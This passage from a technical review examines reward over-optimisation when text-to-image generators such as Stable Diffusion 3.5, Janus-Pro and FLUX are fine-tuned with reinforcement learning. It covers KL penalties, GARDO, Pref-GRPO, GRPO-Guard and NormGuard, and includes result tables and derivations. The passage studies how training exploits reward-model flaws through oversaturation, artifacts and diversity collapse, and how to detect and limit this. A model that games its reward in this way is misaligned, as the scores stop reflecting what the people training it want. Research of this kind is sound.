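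The answer depends on whether the objective includes a KL penalty. With the penalty, the exact solution given earlier shows that two images with the same proxy reward keep the relative odds they had in the reference model. B would therefore remain 39 times as likely as C, however small the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, the objective does not determine those odds.

The definition does not cover loss of variety, because $J$ averages over single images. A generator that returns the same excellent picture every time is not penalised for the repetition. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) therefore separates semantic collapse, where the content becomes unrecognisable, from diversity collapse, and measures each differently.

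### Flow-GRPO with and without the KL penalty

Liu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium separately on GenEval, the OCR reward and PickScore, each with and without the KL penalty. The last three columns of the table are held-out metrics. One of them, DeQA, measures visible distortion and damaged texture. The first row gives the starting scores for GenEval, text accuracy and PickScore, in that order.

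| Training reward | KL penalty | Score on its own task | Aesthetic score | DeQA | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.63 / 0.59 / 21.72 | 5.39 | 4.07 | 0.87 |
| GenEval | yes | 0.95 | 5.25 | 4.01 | 1.03 |
| GenEval | no | 0.95 | 4.93 | 2.77 | 0.44 |
| OCR | yes | 0.92 | 5.32 | 4.06 | 0.95 |
| OCR | no | 0.93 | 5.13 | 3.66 | 0.58 |
| PickScore | yes | 23.31 | 5.92 | 4.22 | 1.28 |
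| PickScore | no | 23.41 | 6.15 | 4.16 | 1.24 |

Without the penalty, training on GenEval lowered DeQA by about a third and halved ImageReward. Training on the OCR reward also lowered these scores, but by less. The penalty prevented most of these losses and hardly changed the final task scores. It slowed training, but Liu and colleagues stress that it differs from stopping early, because the penalised run eventually reaches the full reward with its image quality intact.

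In the PickScore run without the penalty, images converged on a single style, and different random seeds gave nearly identical pictures. The table has no measure of variety, so the two PickScore runs look equally good there. The run without the penalty also has the highest aesthetic score. Liu and colleagues suspect that the quality scores held up because PickScore overlaps with the metrics used to check it, so those scores are weak evidence that the images were undamaged.

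### Two accounts of the OCR reward

Liu and colleagues conclude that very little over-optimisation occurred. A paper by He and colleagues illustrates the opposite with images they attribute to Flow-GRPO. The image generated after training on the OCR reward has the right word on the storefront, but it is noisy and full of artifacts, and its background is blurred.

The two papers disagree more in their conclusions than in their numbers. He et al. retrained the same generator with several settings. The table shows the runs that differ only in the KL weight $\beta$. In all of them, the advantage is the reward minus the group mean, without the usual division by the standard deviation. Diversity is the average distance between the vision-network features of images generated from the same prompt.

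| Training reward | $\beta$ | Score on its own task | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.58 (OCR), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| OCR | 0 | 0.92 | 8.32 | 19.37 |
| OCR | 0.01 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| GenEval | 0 | 0.94 | 6.91 | 15.91 |
| GenEval | 0.01 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |

The damage occurs when $\beta$ is zero, and it was slightly worse with the usual division restored. In that setting, OCR training raised text accuracy to 0.93 but lowered HPSv3 to 8.11 and diversity to 18.15, while GenEval training lowered HPSv3 to 6.73 and diversity to 15.6. The OCR run also lowered the GenEval score for composition from 0.63 to 0.52.

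Both teams found clear damage without the penalty and little with it, but they differ on how much the penalty holds back performance. Liu and colleagues let the penalised runs continue until they caught up. He and colleagues stopped all runs on a task after the same number of steps, 600 for OCR and 2,000 for GenEval, when the penalised runs were still 6 and 13 points behind. Their own method is meant to avoid this delay by penalising only images with suspiciously high scores.

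### Why variety disappears

The average reward is highest when the generator produces only the highest-scoring image, so any consistent difference in score between two styles favours dropping the lower-scoring one. Suppose the reference model produces photographs and watercolours equally often, and the photographs score 0.5 higher. The exact solution gives photographs a share of 73% with $\beta = 0.5$ and 99.3% with $\beta = 0.1$. At the lower value, the trained generator would almost never produce watercolours, even though people may be almost evenly split between the two styles.

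*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which generators trained on preference rewards produce similar faces, styles, layouts and tones even when the prompts differ. This problem is broader than the repetition within one prompt that Liu and colleagues saw, which a user notices only after asking for several images. Repetition across prompts also affects someone who asks for one image at a time.

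Most measures of variety compare pairs of images. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* uses the average distance between images, computed with two networks, LPIPS and DreamSim. This distance can also rise because some images are broken, so it is informative only alongside a measure of quality.

### Four rewards on one generator

In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) compared how different rewards affect Janus-Pro, an autoregressive model with 1 billion parameters. They trained it separately with four rewards: HPSv2, the object detector Grounding DINO, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt, and HPSv2 combined with the detector. They tracked eight metrics over about 3,000 training steps.

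In each run, the training reward and metrics of the same kind rose, while others fell. Training on the detector or the VLM judge lowered the preference, aesthetic and DeQA scores. Training on HPSv2 raised the aesthetic score but lowered the scores for composition and agreement with the prompt. Hong and colleagues plot only the first 1,200 steps of the HPSv2 run because its metrics began to collapse soon afterwards. PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not improve steadily in any run.

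Optimising for HPSv2 produced images with vivid backgrounds and oversaturated colours, but less accurate objects and positions. The detector and the VLM judge led to bare scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. The mixture gave steadier, more moderate gains, but its images were still oversaturated.

All four runs also produced structural artifacts, such as bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head. Preference votes and lists of detected objects do not directly measure whether an object is physically coherent, so these faults reduce the generator's reward only slightly.

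Falling metrics do not necessarily mean that the trained generator is worse than the original. On WISE, a benchmark that uses GPT-4o to grade images, all four rewards raised the small Janus-Pro's realism score, from 0.36 to between 0.41 and 0.48. The 7-billion-parameter version started at 0.55, and training on HPSv2 lowered its realism score to 0.47. Its aesthetic score rose from 0.55 to 0.65, but its overall score fell from 0.469 to 0.451. If GPT-4o's grades stand in for the true reward, this generator became worse than its reference model. The results plausibly differ between the two sizes because the small model had many real faults left to correct.

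### A test with 202 pairs of images

Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images to find out whether the rewards could have discouraged the artifacts. The images in each pair came from the same prompt, and people had labelled one as free of artifacts and the other as containing them. Accuracy counts a tie as half correct.

| Model | Clean image higher | Tie | Flawed image higher | Accuracy (%) |
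|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 | 68 |
| UnifiedReward | 86 | 92 | 24 | 65 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58 |
| VLM judge | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56 |
| HPSv2 | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53 |
| DeQA | 104 | 0 | 98 | 51 |
| Aesthetic score | 84 | 0 | 118 | 42 |
| MANIQA, an image-quality network | 80 | 0 | 122 | 39 |

With 202 pairs, chance alone moves the accuracy by 3 or 4 points, so HPSv2 and DeQA are indistinguishable from guessing. The aesthetic score and MANIQA fall further below 50% than chance would easily explain. On these pairs, at least, they tend to give the flawed image the higher score.

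The detector, by contrast, gave both images the same score in 71% of the pairs. When the scores differed, the clean image scored higher 78% of the time. In one pair, for the prompt "a photo of a bird above a scissors", the detector gave both images the maximum score, and HPSv2 scored the flawed one higher (0.299 against 0.280). In that case, training on the detector alone would not discourage the artifact, and training on HPSv2 would encourage it.

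These results also make Flow-GRPO's held-out metrics less reassuring. DeQA stayed at about 4.0 when Liu and colleagues used the KL penalty, which is good evidence that textures remained clean, but DeQA can hardly detect faults in limbs and rackets. Hong and colleagues built an additional reward for artifacts from a small set of labelled images, and it reached 80% on the same pairs.

### A preference reward on FLUX.2

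A flawed reward could degrade the larger Janus-Pro more because it started from a higher level, and FLUX.2-dev starts higher still. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on one reward at a time with DiffusionNFT and compared it with the original model at five points during training. The table shows how often two VLM judges chose the trained model over the original on 1,000 prompts, so 50% means no overall change. Each row shows the checkpoint that did best with Gemini as the judge, and the margins of error are about 2.5 points.

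| Training reward | Gemini 3.5 Flash (%) | GPT-5.4 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena reward model | 50.7 | 41.7 |
| PickScore | 46.1 | 51.7 |
| Checklist of requested content | 36.6 | 36.7 |

In the Arena run, judged quality soon levelled off and then fell while the reward kept rising. The PickScore reward also kept rising, but judged quality in that run was below 50% from the first checkpoint onwards. The losses came from faithfulness to the prompt, which was judged separately. Its results were below 50% for both preference rewards and continued to fall, while aesthetics in the Arena run stayed level or improved. Ban and colleagues explain that a single score lets gains in aesthetics offset losses in faithfulness. If making an image more striking adds 0.6 points and leaving out a requested object subtracts 0.4, the generator gains 0.2 by doing both.

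Training on the checklist alone gave the worst result according to both judges. The images lost detail and sometimes the requested style or scenery, and they resembled the bare scenes that Hong and colleagues obtained with a VLM judge.

Ban and colleagues repeated the preference runs on Ideogram 4, an open model known for its lettering. Training badly damaged the text in its images, so they added an OCR reward to every run. Gemini still chose the trained model only 27% of the time with the Arena reward and 33% with PickScore, and GPT-5.4 chose it 29% and 40% of the time. These losses are much clearer than those on FLUX.2, where the judges disagreed about which preference reward did more harm. All the runs included a KL penalty, though with a very small weight.

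### Why the score can rise after the images stop improving

Some prompts run out of room for real improvement sooner than others. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, scored 50 images for each of 20 prompts and found that the highest scores varied from prompt to prompt. They blame over-optimisation partly on losses of the form

$$L(x) = C - \sum_k w_k R^k(x)$$

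where $R^k$ are the rewards, $w_k$ their weights, and $C$ a single target for all prompts. If the best honest image for a prompt scores 0.8 and the target is 1, only an error in the reward can close the gap.

The constant $C$ cannot be the cause, because differentiating the loss removes it. The argument still applies to any training that keeps pushing for a higher score after the good images have reached their limit. He and colleagues point out that dividing by a tiny standard deviation magnifies even meaningless differences in score, so training with group advantages also keeps pushing.

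Training that follows the reward's gradient can find errors in the reward faster than training that relies on random sampling. If $g$ is the gradient of the reward with respect to the image, a small change $\delta$ raises the reward by about $g\cdot\delta$. Among changes of size $\rho$, one along $g$ gives the largest gain, $\rho\lVert g\rVert$. A random change of the same size to an image with $D$ values typically moves the reward by only $\rho\lVert g\rVert/\sqrt{D}$, and is as likely to lower it as to raise it. An image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 colour values, so a change along the gradient moves the reward roughly 900 times as much as a typical random change. The real advantage is smaller because the generator cannot change each pixel independently, but following the gradient still leads to changes that random sampling would rarely find.

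Some of those changes raise the score without improving the picture. Kim and Sim (2026), in *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models*, compare them to adversarial attacks, in which an almost invisible change to a photograph makes a classifier give the wrong answer. They measure how exposed a reward is by its sharpness, the average drop in score after the worst small change $\epsilon$ to an image:

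$$S = \mathbb{E}\Big[r(x) - \min_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} r(x+\epsilon)\Big]$$

Kim and Sim trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 on HPSv2's gradient and tracked the sharpness along with two held-out metrics. Sharpness correlated negatively with both PickScore (−0.80) and ImageReward (−0.67). This fits their explanation, but the measurements come from successive stages of training, and any two quantities that change steadily over time will be correlated.

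In 2023, *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* reported that DRaFT, a gradient method, raised aesthetic scores more than 200 times faster than the reinforcement learning method DDPO, using the names of 45 common animals as prompts. The images improved at first but eventually collapsed into very similar, high-scoring pictures. The same paper found that training on HPSv2 made images more colourful and less photorealistic. Hong and colleagues later saw much the same effect with reinforcement learning on a different kind of generator, which suggests that it comes from the reward more than from the training method.

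Hong and colleagues cite an earlier hypothesis that gradient methods are more prone to over-optimisation because they use the reward's gradient directly. The difference in speed supports part of this, but it does not show that sampled rewards are safer at the same score. A fair test would compare images from the two kinds of training at the same reward. Images still deteriorated in the runs on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Janus-Pro and FLUX.2, which all used sampled rewards.

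### Detecting over-optimisation

A held-out metric can reveal over-optimisation only if its errors differ from those of the training reward. Ba and colleagues trained a generator on CLIP similarity alone and tracked three other scores, HPS, HP and ICT. HPS is a preference reward. HP and ICT are the team's own earlier rewards. HP scores only the image, while ICT also uses the prompt and was trained on labels based partly on CLIP similarity. The table shows the percentage change from the original generator.

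| Training steps | CLIP | ICT | HPS | HP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | +0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | +3.40 | +0.26 | −0.08 | −0.05 |
| 300 | +6.56 | +4.45 | −2.58 | −1.00 |
| 400 | +7.27 | +6.16 | −2.78 | −4.38 |

A developer who checked only ICT would conclude that training was going well to the end. ICT was more accurate than HPS in the team's own tests, predicting 88% of human choices against 73%, yet the problem was visible in HPS and not in ICT. A single early check would also have missed the later decline, because at step 200 the CLIP score had already risen noticeably and the losses were still negligible.

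Averages can also hide ruined images. If a score rises by 3 points on three images and falls by 5 on a fourth, the average change is +1. Ba and colleagues therefore count images one at a time, using $K$ different rewards. The joint domination rate is the share of images that beat the original generator's on all $K$ rewards, and the joint collapse rate is the share that lose on all of them:

$$\text{JDR}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathbf{R}_i \succ \mathbf{R}_{i,b}\big], \qquad \text{JCR}_K = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathbf{R}_{i,b} \succ \mathbf{R}_i\big]$$

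Here $\mathbf{R}_i$ holds the $K$ scores of image $i$, $\mathbf{R}_{i,b}$ holds those of the original generator's image, and $\succ$ means better on every reward. An image that gains on the training reward by exploiting an error usually loses on another reward, so it does not count towards the first rate. But if all $K$ rewards have the same weakness, the image still counts as an improvement.

A small experiment in *Can We Predict The Human Preference For Text-to-Image Content Prior To Generation*, by Kim and Mills (2026), suggests that common preference rewards overlap. They used a small network to choose promising starting noise for 100 prompts and compared the results with ordinary images. With their best-performing network, HPSv2 rose for 58 prompts and HPSv3 for 61. Both rose for 43, compared with about 35 if the two were independent. ImageReward rose for only 43 prompts, and it and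 HPSv3 both rose for 29, close to the 26 expected by chance. A hundred prompts give only rough estimates, but ImageReward also did best among the existing models on Hong and colleagues' pairs. It is probably more useful than HPSv3 or PickScore for checking a generator trained with HPSv2.

VLM judges are more flexible than fixed metrics, but in the FLUX.2 results two capable judges ranked the same runs in opposite orders, so human comparison is still needed to check them. Ban and colleagues submitted their final models, trained on combined rewards, to blind human votes on the Arena leaderboard, but the evidence that the single-reward runs declined comes only from VLMs.

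Examining individual failures reveals faults that an overall win rate does not show. One of the models trained on combined rewards won 64% of comparisons with the original FLUX.2 when Gemini was the judge. Ban and colleagues looked through 205 of its failures and found two recurring faults. The model added unrequested garbled text, for example on a napkin, and it drifted towards photorealism even when the prompt specified a storybook illustration.

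Human votes can miss a loss of variety if voters see only one image from each generator. They cannot tell whether a generator would produce nearly the same image again, so a test for loss of variety has to show several images for each prompt.

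## Limiting over-optimisation during training

Developers who have to work with a flawed reward can still change how training uses it. They most commonly add a KL penalty, which keeps the generator close to the reference model. Newer methods apply the penalty selectively, replace scores with comparisons, limit the size of updates or smooth the reward's gradient.

### Why a KL penalty helps

For a single prompt, training with a KL penalty maximises

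$$\sum_x p(x)\,r(x)\;-\;\beta\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the trained generator produces image $x$. Suppose a tiny amount of probability $\eta$ moves from image $x_1$ to image $x_2$. The objective changes by

$$\eta\Big[\Big(r(x_2)-\beta\log\frac{p(x_2)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\Big)-\Big(r(x_1)-\beta\log\frac{p(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}\Big)\Big]$$

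If the bracket is positive, the move improves the objective, and if it is negative, the opposite move does. At the optimum $p^*$, no move can help, so $r(x)-\beta\log\big(p^*(x)/p_{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$ must have the same value for every image. Solving for $p^*$ gives the exact solution stated earlier, the reference distribution reweighted by $\exp(r/\beta)$. For any two images, He and colleagues write the result as

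$$\frac{p^*(x_1)}{p^*(x_2)}=\frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x_2)}\,\exp\Big(\frac{r(x_1)-r(x_2)}{\beta}\Big)$$

Suppose two images are equally likely before training and their rewards differ by 0.2. With $\beta=0.1$, training favours the higher-scoring image by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7. With $\beta=0.02$, the factor is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000.

The penalty protects against errors in the reward through the first fraction. Suppose the higher-scoring image is a noisy one that the reward overrates, and the reference model produces it once for every thousand good images. With $\beta=0.1$, the good image is still about 135 times as likely as the noisy one after training. With $\beta=0.02$, the noisy image is about 22 times as likely as the good one. The penalty works because the images a reward overrates are usually ones the reference model rarely produces. It gives much less protection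 against faults that the reference model already produces often, such as malformed hands.

### What the penalty costs

The same fraction also limits improvements. If two images have the same reward but the reference model hardly ever produces one of them, that image remains rare after training, even if it is excellent. To measure this effect, He and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on prompts for one to nine objects and tested it on prompts for ten and eleven. The table shows the model's accuracy after 2,000 steps.

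| KL weight $\beta$ | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.28 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 0.01 | 0.56 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.15 |

The stronger penalty reduced accuracy everywhere. The weaker one slowed learning on the trained counts but made almost no difference on the new ones. All the runs had the same number of steps, so the table does not show whether the generator was learning more slowly or had a lower limit on what it could learn.

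Longer training can make up for the delay, as it did for Liu and colleagues. The penalty changes the result towards which training moves, whereas stopping early leaves the generator partway to an over-optimised result. But longer training with a penalty can also lower other scores. When He and colleagues trained on GenEval with DiffusionNFT and a penalty, the GenEval score rose from 0.72 at step 400 to 0.90 at step 1,200, but HPSv3 fell from 11.51 to 10.04 and ImageReward from 1.14 to 0.89. Both were still above their starting values of 9.70 and 0.83, though the aesthetic score was not.

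### Penalising only suspicious images

He and colleagues designed GARDO to avoid this cost. They reason that an image needs a penalty only if its proxy reward is misleading, and they look for such images by comparing the proxy with two auxiliary rewards, an aesthetic predictor and ImageReward. For each reward, let $w$ be the share of the other images in the batch that an image beats. Its suspicion score is

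$$U = w_{\text{proxy}} - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(w_{\text{aesthetic}}+w_{\text{ImageReward}}\big)$$

A storefront sign that beats 90% of the batch on OCR reward, but only 10% on aesthetics and 20% on ImageReward, scores $0.90-0.15=0.75$, where 0.15 is the average of the last two ranks. A sign that beats 90%, 80% and 70% on the same three measures scores 0.15. Using ranks avoids having to convert the three scales to the same units.

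GARDO applies the KL penalty only to the images with the highest suspicion scores, initially the top 10%. This share grows by a tenth when the average suspicion rises above its range over the previous 20 rounds, and shrinks by a tenth when it falls below that range. GARDO uses the auxiliary rewards only to select which images to penalise, so it does not train the generator to raise them. But it can miss faults that those rewards don't detect. In Hong and colleagues' test with flawed images, for example, the aesthetic predictor more often gave the higher score to the flawed image than to the clean one.

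GARDO also replaces the reference model with the current generator at least every 100 steps, and sooner if the KL divergence passes a threshold. This stops the penalty from holding the generator close to a mediocre starting model, but it also weakens the protection. If every image carried the penalty and each stage reached its exact optimum, $k$ stages would multiply the original probabilities by $\exp(kr/\beta)$, so twenty stages with $\beta=0.04$ would have the same effect as one with $\beta=0.002$. Real stages are too short to reach the optimum, but the refreshed penalty still limits only how fast the generator drifts, not how far it can drift in total.

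The last part of GARDO encourages variety. It uses features from the vision network DINOv3 to measure the distance between each image in a group and the most similar other image. If the image's advantage is positive, it is multiplied by that distance. For example, if two good images have an advantage of 1 and distances of 0.3 and 0.05, their advantages become 0.3 and 0.05, so the near-duplicate has much less influence. Negative advantages stay the same, so a bad image is not rewarded for being unusual.

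The next table compares GARDO with an ordinary KL penalty on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Training reward | Method | Steps | Score on its own task | HPSv3 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.58 (OCR), 0.63 (GenEval) | 9.70 | 21.84 |
| OCR | KL penalty | 600 | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.32 |
| OCR | GARDO | 600 | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.60 |
| OCR | GARDO | 1,400 | 0.96 | 9.51 | 21.03 |
| GenEval | KL penalty | 2,000 | 0.81 | 10.17 | 21.73 |
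| GenEval | GARDO without the variety term | 2,000 | 0.95 | 8.61 | 19.98 |
| GenEval | GARDO | 2,000 | 0.95 | 9.27 | 24.95 |

On the OCR task, the model learned about as fast with GARDO as without a penalty, and HPSv3 and diversity stayed near their starting values. On GenEval, GARDO also reached the full score, but HPSv3 ended below both its starting value and the result with an ordinary penalty. In the counting experiment, GARDO matched the unpenalised run on one to nine objects (0.77) and did better on ten (0.38 against 0.28).

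The high diversity on GenEval is less certain than it looks, because DINOv3 supplied both the training signal and the measurement. With DiffusionNFT as the training algorithm, GARDO reached 0.95 on GenEval and raised HPSv3 to 12.17, but diversity fell by a third, from 21.84 to 14.57. Without any penalty, it fell further, to 11.78. He and colleagues judged all these results with reward models and other automatic metrics, two of which, ImageReward and the aesthetic score, had also helped to choose which images to penalise.

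### Replacing scores with comparisons

Group advantages can magnify trivial differences in reward. Suppose a preference reward gives four similar images scores of 0.280, 0.281, 0.282 and 0.283. Their standard deviation is about 0.0011, so the advantages run from −1.34 to 1.34, as they did for the images with one to four giraffes. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, call this an "illusory advantage" and blame it for over-optimisation. When they trained with HPSv2 as the reward, image quality collapsed at around step 160, with severe oversaturation. With UnifiedReward, the images shifted towards an unnaturally dark style.

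Their method replaces the scores with win rates. UnifiedReward-Think, a VLM that compares two images, judges every pair in a group of $G$ images, and the reward for image $i$ is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbf{1}\big[x_i\succ x_j\big]$$

Training then converts the win rates into group advantages as usual. Wang and colleagues argue that win rates are more spread out than scores, so dividing by their standard deviation no longer magnifies small gaps. The arithmetic doesn't support this part of their explanation. If the comparisons rank the four images above in the same order as their scores, the win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and the advantages again run from −1.34 to 1.34.

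Win rates remove the incentive to produce extreme scores. If the last image scored 0.300 instead of 0.283, its ordinary advantage would rise to 1.73 and the other three images would all have negative advantages. The win rates would not change, because the image already ranked first. In a group of eight, the image that wins every comparison has an advantage of about 1.5, while a single outlier in the raw scores can reach 2.6. Judging both images together can also be more accurate, as Qian and colleagues found.

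A simpler remedy is to subtract the mean without dividing, but this prevented little of the damage in He and colleagues' OCR and GenEval runs. Scores from a detector or an OCR program are usually more spread out than preference scores, so those runs do not directly test Wang and colleagues' explanation.

Wang and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev on 5,000 prompts with groups of eight images. To separate the effect of win rates from that of the new judge, they also converted ordinary UnifiedReward scores into win rates. Their benchmark, UniGenBench, uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge how well images follow the prompt.

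| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3 | 62.9 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.3 | 68.1 | 22.91 | 1.39 | 6.35 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

Converting the scores to win rates added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, and changing to a better judge added another 5.1, so most of the improvement in following prompts came from the judge. Wang and colleagues nevertheless regard the win rates as the main stabilising factor, because the conversion alone greatly reduced the drift towards dark images. Their evidence is a set of sample images. The three quality metrics on the right are not reliable evidence either way, since they also rose for the generator trained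 on HPSv2, whose images were oversaturated.

No human raters compared the trained generators, but five annotators checked Gemini's verdicts on 400 individual requirements, and Gemini agreed with the majority on 83% of them. In another test, Wang and colleagues reversed a random 10% of the pairwise verdicts during training, and the UniGenBench score fell only to 67.9. Random errors partly cancel out over many comparisons, so this result is weak evidence about a judge with a consistent bias, which generators learn to exploit.

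Comparing every pair takes more computation. Computing the rewards took 7 seconds per training step instead of 3 for groups of eight, and 22 seconds instead of 5 for groups of sixteen.

An earlier method compares prompts instead of images. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-aware Reward Optimization for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Models*, introduced TextNorm, which leaves the reward model untouched but recalculates its output. A language model or a set of rules writes prompts that resemble the original but mean something different, such as "three dogs" for "two dogs". The reward model scores the image against all of them, and the new reward is

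$$r'(x,c)=\frac{\exp\big(r(x,c)/\tau\big)}{\exp\big(r(x,c)/\tau\big)+\sum_j\exp\big(r(x,c_j)/\tau\big)}$$

where the $c_j$ are the altered prompts and $\tau$ controls how strongly differences count. Suppose image A scores 1.0 for "two dogs", 0.9 for "three dogs" and 0 for "two cats", while image B scores 0.9, 0.2 and 0. With $\tau=0.5$, the new rewards are 0.51 for A and 0.71 for B. Image A had the higher original score, but the reward model could barely tell whether it showed two dogs or three. Anything that raises an image's score equally for every prompt, such as general attractiveness, cancels out, as it does in Su and colleagues' CrossPairs.

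To test reward models, Kim and colleagues built a benchmark called TIA2. It has 550 prompts, with 50 images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 for each. 150 of the prompts describe one to six objects of the same kind, 300 describe two different objects together, and 100 come from existing collections. Three people marked each of the 27,500 images as matching the prompt or not, and by majority vote 42% matched. The next table gives the probability that a reward model scores a randomly chosen matching image higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one.

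| Reward | Varied prompts | Counting | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.671 | 0.595 | 0.717 |
| ImageReward | 0.761 | 0.657 | 0.774 |
| PickScore | 0.747 | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| TextNorm | 0.788 | 0.807 | 0.844 |

TextNorm's results here also depend on averaging ImageReward with PickScore. Across all prompts, normalising PickScore alone raised its result from 0.764 to 0.780, and adding the second model raised it to 0.822. The choice of altered prompts was essential, because random ones lowered the result to 0.641.

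Kim and colleagues then used the rewards to select images from Stable Diffusion 2.1 and to fine-tune it. People judged how well the results matched the prompts, and TextNorm won twice as many comparisons as the baseline rewards. This is direct human evidence, but the generator is old and people judged only agreement with the prompt.

### Limiting the size of updates

Flow-GRPO also restrains training by clipping each step's probability ratio. *Stepwise Credit Assignment for GRPO on Flow-Matching Models* (2026) points out that clipping has no effect if developers update the generator only once per batch, because the ratio is then always 1. Clipping should help with several updates per batch, but *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) found that it barely worked for the steps that training tries to make more likely.

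The problem comes from the Gaussian noise in each denoising step. Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the old and new generators' predictions for a step, $\epsilon$ the random noise drawn at that step, and $s_t$ the standard deviation of the noise added to each value. The logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log\rho_t=-\frac{\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert^2}{2s_t^2}-\frac{\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon}{s_t}$$

The second term is as likely to be positive as negative, but the first is always negative and grows with the square of the change. If $\lVert\Delta\mu\rVert$ is four times $s_t$, only about 2% of steps have a ratio above 1. Steps with a positive advantage therefore almost never reach the upper limit, and training can keep raising their probability. In a Flow-GRPO run, Wang and colleagues observed no clipping at the upper limit. They often observed clipping at the lower limit, which restrains steps with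 negative advantages, but only at the final denoising step.

GRPO-Guard adds the first term back and multiplies by $s_t$, which leaves $-\Delta\mu\cdot\epsilon$. This quantity is centred on zero, and its spread no longer depends directly on the noise level, so one clipping range works much better for all steps. Gradients in Flow-GRPO were also about 20 times as large at some steps as at others, and GRPO-Guard reduced this factor to about 2.5 by reweighting the steps.

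Wang and colleagues tested the method without a KL penalty. The FLUX.1-dev runs used DanceGRPO, a close relative of Flow-GRPO. In the table, image quality is the average of HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward, scaled so that the untrained generator scores 1.

| Generator | Training reward | Task score, usual clipping | Task score, GRPO-Guard | Quality, usual clipping | Quality, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
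| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | GenEval | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | OCR | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
| FLUX.1-dev | OCR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

GRPO-Guard prevented nearly all of the measured loss in three of the four runs on GenEval and OCR, but less than a third of it in the fourth, Stable Diffusion with GenEval. The learning rate for Stable Diffusion was a third of that in the Flow-GRPO runs, which may account for some of the difference. In the PickScore run with the usual clipping, the quality score rose even though body proportions became distorted and different random seeds produced almost the same face.

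Human evaluators compared 100 pairs of images for the GenEval and OCR tasks and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard, for image quality and overall, to training with no working restraint. The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* adds a comparison with Flow-GRPO under a KL penalty of 0.04 on the OCR task, scored by reward models. The penalty slowed Flow-GRPO substantially, while GRPO-Guard learned faster and kept a higher quality score. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that better clipping cannot correct flaws in the reward.

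Pan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGuard*, limit a more specific change. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore with DiffusionNFT and two other methods, and found that the velocities the network predicts became 5–15% longer at every denoising step. This matters because the image is the starting noise minus the sum of all the velocities. If every velocity becomes longer by a fraction $\delta$ and keeps its direction, the final latent changes from $x_0$ to

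$$x_0'=(1+\delta)\,x_0-\delta\,\epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is the starting noise. For small $\delta$, the average squared size of the latent grows by about $2\delta$, so velocities that are 10% too long add roughly 20%. In the decoded images, the excess appears as harsh contrast, over-sharpened edges and unnatural colours. Pan and colleagues measured the variance of brightness within images and found that training had raised it by 24% in one setting and 46% in another.

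Shortening the velocities after training did not help. The reward stayed nearly the same, but the images still had sharp edges and odd lighting, probably because the rest of the network had adapted to the longer velocities. NormGuard therefore adds a penalty during training:

$$\lambda\,\max\Big(0,\;\frac{\lVert v_\theta\rVert^2-\lVert v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}{\lVert v_{\text{ref}}\rVert^2}\Big)$$

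With $\lambda=1$, the penalty is 0.21 for a velocity 10% longer than the reference model's, and zero for one of the same length or shorter. A KL penalty would also apply to a change in direction, which the generator may need in order to add a missing object.

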